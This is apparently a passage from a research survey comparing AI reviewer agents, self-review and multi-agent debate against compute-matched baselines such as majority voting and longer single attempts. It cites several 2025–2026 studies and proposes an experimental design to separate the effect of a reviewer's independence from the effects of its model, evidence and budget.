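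| Resource | How a reviewer can change it |
|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | The reviewer may reason at length before its verdict |
| All tokens, read or written | The reviewer reads the artifact, and the worker reads the critique |
| Money | The reviewer may run on a cheaper or more expensive model |
| Time | A review has to wait for the draft, while separate attempts can run in parallel |
| Independent samples | The budget pays for one reviewed draft instead of several attempts |
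| Calls to tools and checkers | The reviewer may run tests that the worker never ran |

PACE then splits the gain over a single pass into two parts. Let *s* be the accuracy of the multi-agent system and *g* the accuracy of one pass by one agent. Let *b* be the best accuracy that anyone could reach with the system's resources if no agent read another's output. Then

*s* − *g* = (*s* − *b*) + (*b* − *g*)

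The first part is the coordination effect and the second is the compute effect. When a worker rechecks its output in its own conversation, that is extra thinking by one agent, so it counts toward *b*. A reviewer in a fresh session reads another agent's output, so anything it adds beyond *b* is part of the coordination effect.

Nobody knows *b* exactly, but any baseline that stays within the system's resources gives a minimum for it. In one debate study that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, 4.5 points more than the single-answer average of 67.0%. A vote over the five agents' first answers, given before they read one another's, was right 74.7% of the time, so the coordination effect was −3.1 points or lower.

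PACE also treats a baseline as support for a claimed gain only if the baseline used at least as much of every matched resource as the system and still did worse. If the baseline used no more of any matched resource and did at least as well, the gain is ruled out. Any other result is inconclusive. Researchers have to choose which resources to match before seeing the results, since otherwise they could pick the ones that favor their system.

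### The missing baselines in a review experiment

Tanveer's experiment with olympiad problems had no sampling baseline, but Tanveer reports the token counts needed to design one. The worker used 668 tokens per problem without review. The system used 2,207 with self-review and 3,511 with gpt-oss-20b, the reviewer from another model family.

2,207 ÷ 668 ≈ 3.3

3,511 ÷ 668 ≈ 5.3

Self-review therefore used about as much compute as 3.3 unreviewed answers, and the other reviewer about as much as 5.3. The missing baselines are majority votes over three and five answers. Each would use slightly less compute than the corresponding reviewed system, so a vote that did at least as well would rule out a gain from review. If the votes did worse, crediting the reviewer under PACE's rule would first require a comparison with votes over four and six answers, which use slightly more compute.

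The results of those votes can't be predicted from the worker's accuracy of 52% alone. If the worker always solved the same 52 problems and always failed the other 48, voting would leave accuracy at 52%. If it had a 52% chance of solving each problem and never gave the same wrong answer twice, a vote over three answers would reach about 65% and a vote over five about 86%. The reviewed systems scored 58% and 64%, between these extremes, so only running the votes could show whether voting does better than review.

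Researchers can also estimate the cost of a review in advance. Let *c* be the length of the problem, *l* the length of an answer, *v* the length of the critique and *q* the share of drafts that the reviewer rejects. Counting everything the models read and write, a system with one review and at most one revision costs about

1 + (*c* + *l* + *v*) ÷ (*c* + *l*) + *q*·(*c* + 2*l* + *v*) ÷ (*c* + *l*)

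unreviewed answers. For a problem of 200 tokens, answers of 600, critiques of 300 and a rejection rate of one half, this comes to 1 + 1.4 + 1.1, or about 3.4.

The length of the review can affect token use more than the number of revisions does. In Tanveer's experiment, gpt-oss-20b rejected fewer than half as many answers as the self-reviewer but added 1.8 times as many tokens. The two reviewers are different models, and token counts don't reflect differences in their prices. Matching budgets in dollars instead of tokens could therefore change the number of votes used in the comparison.

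### What happened to the gains from debate

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied PACE to nine published studies with 516 multi-agent configurations. Five of the studies compared the same systems with both a single pass and repeated samples, which gave 318 pairs of comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the single pass in 123 pairs, but in 53 of those (43%) it did not beat the repeated samples.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimates that only 15 of those 53 leads over the single pass were large enough to distinguish from chance. Across the eight studies with sampled or resource-matched baselines, the multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 points less accurate than the baselines. The gap was 1.2 points when studies matched a specific resource, but only two studies did this.

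These averages do not show how often multi-agent systems fail in general, because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi selected the nine studies without a systematic search, and six of them were designed to test whether multi-agent gains were real. The averages are also a poor guide to how well reviewers perform. A debater solves the whole problem and may give up a right answer to agree with the others, while a reviewer only has to judge an answer and may have evidence that the worker lacks.

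PACE's own experiment also used debate. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, discussed 250 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark over three rounds and got 56.7% right. A vote over 16 separate answers got 58.1% right and used fewer tokens per question (13,982 against 19,571). At equal tokens, debate scored an estimated 1.5 points lower than voting. The 95% confidence interval for debate's advantage ran from −6.5 to 3.5 points, which rules out a large benefit from debate but not a small one.

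The debate made 15 calls per question but used about as much compute as 22 separate answers, because the agents also read one another's messages. Beating a vote over 15 answers would therefore not show that debate is better at an equal budget. Discussion also made agreement a less reliable sign that an answer was correct. The debaters unanimously chose a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers.

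The experiment included a placebo debate, in which the agents received messages of about the same length taken from a different question. Accuracy with the placebo was 55.0%, only 1.7 points lower than with real messages, so most of what the debate achieved did not depend on the content of the agents' messages.

A second task gave each agent different clues, so the group needed to communicate. One agent with all the clues scored 92.5%, while real debate scored 18.2%, below the 24.8% for placebo debate and the 25% expected from guessing. Real debate did beat a vote with nearly the same number of tokens, which scored 1.0%, but that difference alone doesn't show that the agents benefited from sharing clues.

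The clues that all agents had in common pointed to a wrong answer, and irrelevant messages often made agents abandon that answer. All five agents passed on all their private clues in only 6% of cases. A system can therefore beat an equal-budget vote by a wide margin without using the information it was built to share, and detecting this requires a placebo, such as irrelevant messages.

### Self-review compared with repeated answers

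*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) comes closer to testing review, because in several of its seven methods a model criticizes and rewrites its answer. The study tested the methods on two mathematics benchmarks, using Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

To match the budgets, Mirzaei generated 16 answers to each of 150 questions per benchmark, then repeatedly drew smaller groups from these answers and took the majority answer in each. This gave a curve of accuracy against tokens, which Mirzaei used to compare each method with a majority vote at the method's measured token count, including all tokens in its critiques.

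In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than the vote, and in ten the method was reliably worse. In all ten, the model inspected its own work. For example, the largest model got 66.7% of competition problems right after three rounds of criticism and rewriting, which used 2,627 tokens per question. A vote with the same number of tokens got 73.0%, and a single unreviewed answer got 66.7% with only 543 tokens.

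Counting only the tokens that models write favors self-review, because a model also has to read the work it reviews. In one self-review method, the model chooses the best of its own answers. When Mirzaei also counted the tokens read by this method, the method's deficit grew from 7.7 to 9.1 points for the smallest model on grade-school problems.

The same method allows an even closer comparison, because the model and the vote can use the same eight answers.

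| Model and benchmark | Model picks the best answer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, grade-school problems | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B, competition problems | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B, grade-school problems | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B, competition problems | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B, grade-school problems | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7B, competition problems | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Judging the answers was significantly worse than taking a vote among them for the two smaller models, but not for the largest. Frontier models may judge well enough to beat the vote, but the study does not test this. Criticism and rewriting did not catch up with the vote as model size increased, and were still 3.6 and 6.3 points behind it at 7 billion parameters.

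A method can also look efficient because its reviewer never rejects an answer. In Reflexion, one of the seven methods, the model tries again only if it marks its own answer wrong. The smallest model marked every answer correct, so it never retried and used little more compute than a single answer requires.

Reading also leaves a worker less room to reason when the context is short. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, calculate that room as the context size minus the question, the text from earlier attempts or other agents, and a small overhead. With a 2,000-token limit and a 200-token question, a worker has about 1,800 tokens for reasoning, or about 1,200 if it must also read a 600-token draft.

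Nguyen and colleagues compared voting with debate in 980 settings, matching the context size and the number of agents. Voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of them, but its advantage nearly disappeared when the context was large. A reviewer in a fresh session has its own context, so reading the draft doesn't use up any of the worker's. If the worker revises, it still has to read the critique and its old answer.

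### Dividing a budget between solving and checking

The choice is not only between review and no review, since a developer can buy more attempts, longer attempts or more checks. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared majority votes with a system that checked each solution several times and chose the one with the best average score. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, then *S* solutions with *V* checks each cost

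*S*·(1 + λ*V*)

In the main experiment, each check used twice as much compute as generating a solution (λ = 2), and each solution received up to 32 checks. One solution with 32 checks therefore used as much compute as 65 unchecked solutions. Counting all compute, checking needed eight times as much as voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to do better by 3.8%. Checking looked far more efficient when both methods had the same number of solutions, because that comparison leaves out the compute used for the checks.

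That extra accuracy was possible because voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, while a checker can pick out a right answer that only a minority of solutions reach. Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing both checks and solutions as the budget grows, with solutions increasing 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Their models are older and mostly small, so the exact ratios may not hold for current models.

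A longer first attempt can also substitute for a review. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) gave a small Qwen model 500 competition problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. They then had the same model check its work in a second pass and, separately, doubled the token limit for the first attempt.

| Method | Accuracy | Total tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, 4,096-token limit | 59.0% | 4,313 |
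| Check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 |
| Check only the answers most likely to benefit | 76.3% | 7,104 |
| One attempt, 8,192-token limit | 76.0% | 5,124 |

Checking every answer seems to raise accuracy by 16.5 points over one short attempt. But a longer first attempt was about as accurate as selective checking and used 28% fewer tokens. Many of the short attempts had failed because they ran out of tokens, and the second pass gave the model more tokens to finish.

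On the grade-school problems, checking raised accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6% on the 38 answers that the limit had cut off, but lowered it from 95.7% to 94.6% on the 1,281 complete answers. A reviewer tested on a worker with too small a budget may therefore get credit for completing unfinished work. Dip and colleagues advise setting the first attempt's budget before adding a checker.

*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) compared repeated single-call attempts with an agent that could run and debug its code, on 216 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The budget was up to $2 per problem. The single-call attempts solved more problems than the agent for the same money and for the same number of model calls. Splitting the agent's budget among three runs did not close the gap.

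The result favors sampling partly because repeated sampling could submit many programs to the contest's judge, which identified any correct one, while a single agent run submitted only one solution. In PACE's terms, the two methods had different access to a checker. The agent also tested its own work, so the study doesn't measure the effect of a separate reviewer.

Dong and Shigida derive a rule for choosing among methods when such a judge exists. For a method with success probability *p* and cost *c* per attempt, the best choice has the highest value of

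−ln(1 − *p*) ÷ *c*

Suppose a plain attempt succeeds 30% of the time and costs $0.10, while a reviewed attempt succeeds 70% of the time and costs $0.50. Their values under the rule are 3.6 and 2.4, so plain attempts are the better buy. A budget of $1 covers ten plain attempts, which would all fail 2.8% of the time, or two reviewed attempts, which would both fail 9% of the time. The rule assumes that attempts succeed independently and that the judge never makes a mistake. Without a judge, the user would have ten programs and no sure way to tell which ones work.

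### When a reviewer adds information

Voting and self-review have a common limit, because both draw only on the task and what the model learned in training. Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, express this limit with the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory. If a review *R* depends only on the artifact, and the artifact depends only on the model's weights *W* and the prompt *X*, then for the correct answer *Y*

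I(*Y*; *R*) ≤ I(*Y*; *W*, *X*)

I(*Y*; *R*), the information that the review carries about the correct answer, cannot exceed what the weights and the prompt already contained. This is still true when the reviewer uses the same model in a fresh session. If the reviewer sees only the artifact, it has less information than the worker had.

A test result can overcome the limit because it depends on how the artifact behaves. A source document can do so by supplying a fact that the model never learned. The checker got this kind of evidence from databases in Polat and colleagues' chemistry study and from research records in Queen and colleagues' audits. A reviewer from another model family is an intermediate case, because it gathers no evidence but its weights may contain knowledge that the worker's do not.

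Review without new evidence can still help despite the inequality, because a model rarely makes full use of the information it has. For example, the number 8,633 determines its prime factors, but finding 89 and 97 takes much more work than multiplying them to check. Similarly, a reviewer that sees only the artifact can help when checking is easier than solving. It may also avoid a mistaken assumption that the worker's conversation would reinforce. In both cases the reviewer helps by using computation better, so equal-budget sampling is the right comparison. PACE makes the same qualification about debate among agents with the same evidence.

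Li and Shi tested the argument on 15 difficult programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. Every method had the same token limit per task.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Separate attempts, with tests choosing the best | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| One agent revising after test results | 57.8% | 97.8% |
| Worker and reviewer using test results | 62.2% | 100% |

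Separate attempts worked best with the small budget, but both methods that revised after seeing test results did better with the larger one. The tests identified a correct program whenever one of the separate attempts produced it, so that method failed only on tasks where no attempt was correct. Test results could lead the worker to a correct program that its separate attempts had not produced.

Making the reviewer a separate agent made little difference to accuracy. A single agent with the same test results scored 2.2 points lower, a gap that could be due to chance. The worker and reviewer together did use 28% fewer tokens. The test results had the main effect, but the evidence for it is only two more tasks solved than with sampling. The same tests provided the feedback and determined the final score, so the benefit is likely to be smaller in real projects with incomplete tests.

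A tool helps a reviewer only if it can detect the fault. In a smaller comparison, Li and Shi gave the reviewer the code alone, the code with a linter's report, or the code with test results. The reviewed programs passed on 13, 13 and 14 of the 15 tasks, a difference too small to mean much, but reviews with test results used about 2,600 tokens per task, while the others used about 7,100. The linter could not detect errors that appeared only when the program ran.

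Gathering evidence also uses tokens. In a small test by Guo and colleagues, a reviewer that could search files and run code used 58 to 84 times as many prompt tokens as a chain of checks. The reviewer reached a verdict on 22 of 40 cases in one set and 9 of 20 in another. It made fewer mistakes on the cases it decided, but there were too few cases to show whether the evidence justified the extra tokens.

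### Two tests of feedback against fresh attempts

Even giving a model accurate test results may work no better than having it start again. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) studied 290 cases in which a very small code model had failed the visible tests on all eight earlier attempts. The model then made four more attempts under each of several conditions, with the same limit on how much text it could write.

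| What the model received | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Its failed code | 8 |
| Its failed code and generic advice | 11 |
| Its failed code and facts from running it | 26 |
| The original task only | 26 |

The generic advice was a placebo with the same layout and number of points as the facts. The model solved 15 more cases with the facts than with the placebo, so their content seems to have mattered. But fresh attempts did as well as attempts given the facts. Seeing the failed code appears to have hurt the model's performance, and the facts made up for that. The advantage over the placebo reversed in a small follow-up sample, so whether the facts themselves help is not settled.

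A stronger model gave a different result on a task where improvements could build on one another. In *SIMAUTHOR* (Wang, Piao and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs that imitate medical signals, such as heart sounds from patients with a particular valve disease. A conventional program compared the simulated signals with real recordings and returned a score and a report on where they differed. The model then used the report to revise an earlier simulator.

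With 100 attempts each, SimAuthor scored higher than separate attempts on all six tasks. For the valve disease aortic stenosis, it scored 0.557 compared with 0.184, on a scale from 0 to 1. SimAuthor used about 3.8 times as many tokens, so Wang and colleagues also tested about 380 separate attempts. SimAuthor still scored higher, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the difference.

Without the detailed report, SimAuthor's score fell on every task, and for aortic stenosis it fell to 0.152, below the score for sampling. When the researchers scored the selected simulators with a model that had played no part in the revisions, they did better than those from sampling on four tasks. This makes it less likely that SimAuthor had only learned to score well on its own scoring program.

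SimAuthor is good evidence that feedback helps when it contains new information, but it has no independent reviewer agent. Its advantage probably also depends on the task, because a simulator can improve a little with each revision, while İşcan counted a program as solved only if it passed every test.

### When there is nothing to count

A plain majority vote fails for programs and reports because even correct ones rarely match word for word. For programs, the baseline can instead run every candidate on the same inputs and vote on the outputs, as N-version programming does, or use tests to choose among the candidates. If the reviewer can run those tests, the baseline must be able to run them too, or the comparison will measure access to the tests. The tests that decide the final score should stay hidden from both the reviewer and the baseline.

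For reports and other open-ended work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends generating several versions and having one more model call choose among or combine them, using the same total number of tokens as the system under test. PACE's software can also select the version most similar to the others. Similarity is a weak substitute for correctness, since several reports may repeat the same mistake.

The call that reads all the versions is also a kind of reviewer, so this baseline tests whether criticizing one draft works better than choosing among several. A model that chooses poorly can make the baseline too weak, as happened in Mirzaei's study, where small models picked worse answers than a vote did. A longer first attempt avoids this problem and makes a useful second baseline. It would also suit coding agents such as those of Zhang and colleagues, whose self-check gates often use more compute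 than a separate critic.

### An experiment to separate the causes

An experiment would need several conditions, each differing from another in as few ways as possible, to separate the effect of a reviewer's independence from the effects of its model, evidence and budget.

| Condition | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's model takes a second look in the original conversation | One unreviewed answer | The value of any second look, including its computation |
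| Worker's model reviews in a fresh session | The second look in the original conversation | Separation from the conversation |
| Another model reviews in a fresh session | The fresh review by the worker's model | The other model's ability and its different errors |
| Worker makes several attempts with equal tokens | Each kind of review | Whether review is the better use of the budget |
| Worker gets a critique from another problem | The real critique | The content of the critique |
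| Reviewer model does the task alone with equal tokens | Its review of the worker | Whether the worker is needed at all |

The experiment could run as follows:

1. The worker answers every problem 16 times, after the researchers have set a sensible limit for a single attempt. They choose one answer in advance as the draft for every review condition. The full set provides votes at different budgets, as in Mirzaei's study.
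2. Each reviewer gets the same request, draft, instructions and tools. The only addition in the same-context condition is the original conversation.
3. The worker revises each rejected draft once. For the placebo, it revises the same rejected drafts with critiques of similar length from other problems.
4. The researchers record all six of PACE's resources, along with the detection rate, false rejections, repairs and damage.
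5. They compare each review with a vote that costs slightly less and one that costs slightly more. For code and reports, they use one of the replacements for voting.

Keeping the rejections the same in the placebo condition separates the effect of the critique's wording from the effect of being rejected. If the placebo leads to as many repairs as the real critique, the worker probably benefited from trying again. The worker may notice that a critique concerns another problem and ignore it, so a second placebo with generic advice, like İşcan's, would be a useful check. Either placebo could still do harm, since irrelevant messages changed many answers in PACE's experiment.

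Comparing review in the same context with review in a fresh session requires two tests. The first allows one review in each setting, to test whether separation improves a single review. The second gives both settings the same number of tokens, to test which one a developer should choose on a fixed budget. After a long job, the fresh session could have a large advantage in the second test because it doesn't have to read the conversation. The tokens needed for one review that includes the conversation might be enough for several reviews of the artifact alone.

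A strong reviewer may raise a weak worker's score by solving the task itself and putting the answer in its critique. Testing the reviewer model alone helps avoid mistaking this for a benefit of review. In Xiang and colleagues' programming experiment, Claude working alone solved more problems than the setup in which it reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, at about half the cost.

The problems should include mistakes the worker made naturally, not only planted ones. The experiment also has to be large enough to detect modest effects. If two conditions give different outcomes on 15% of problems, the experiment needs about 470 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points. Tanveer used 100 and Mirzaei 150 per benchmark, so studies of that size could easily miss a benefit that would matter in practice.
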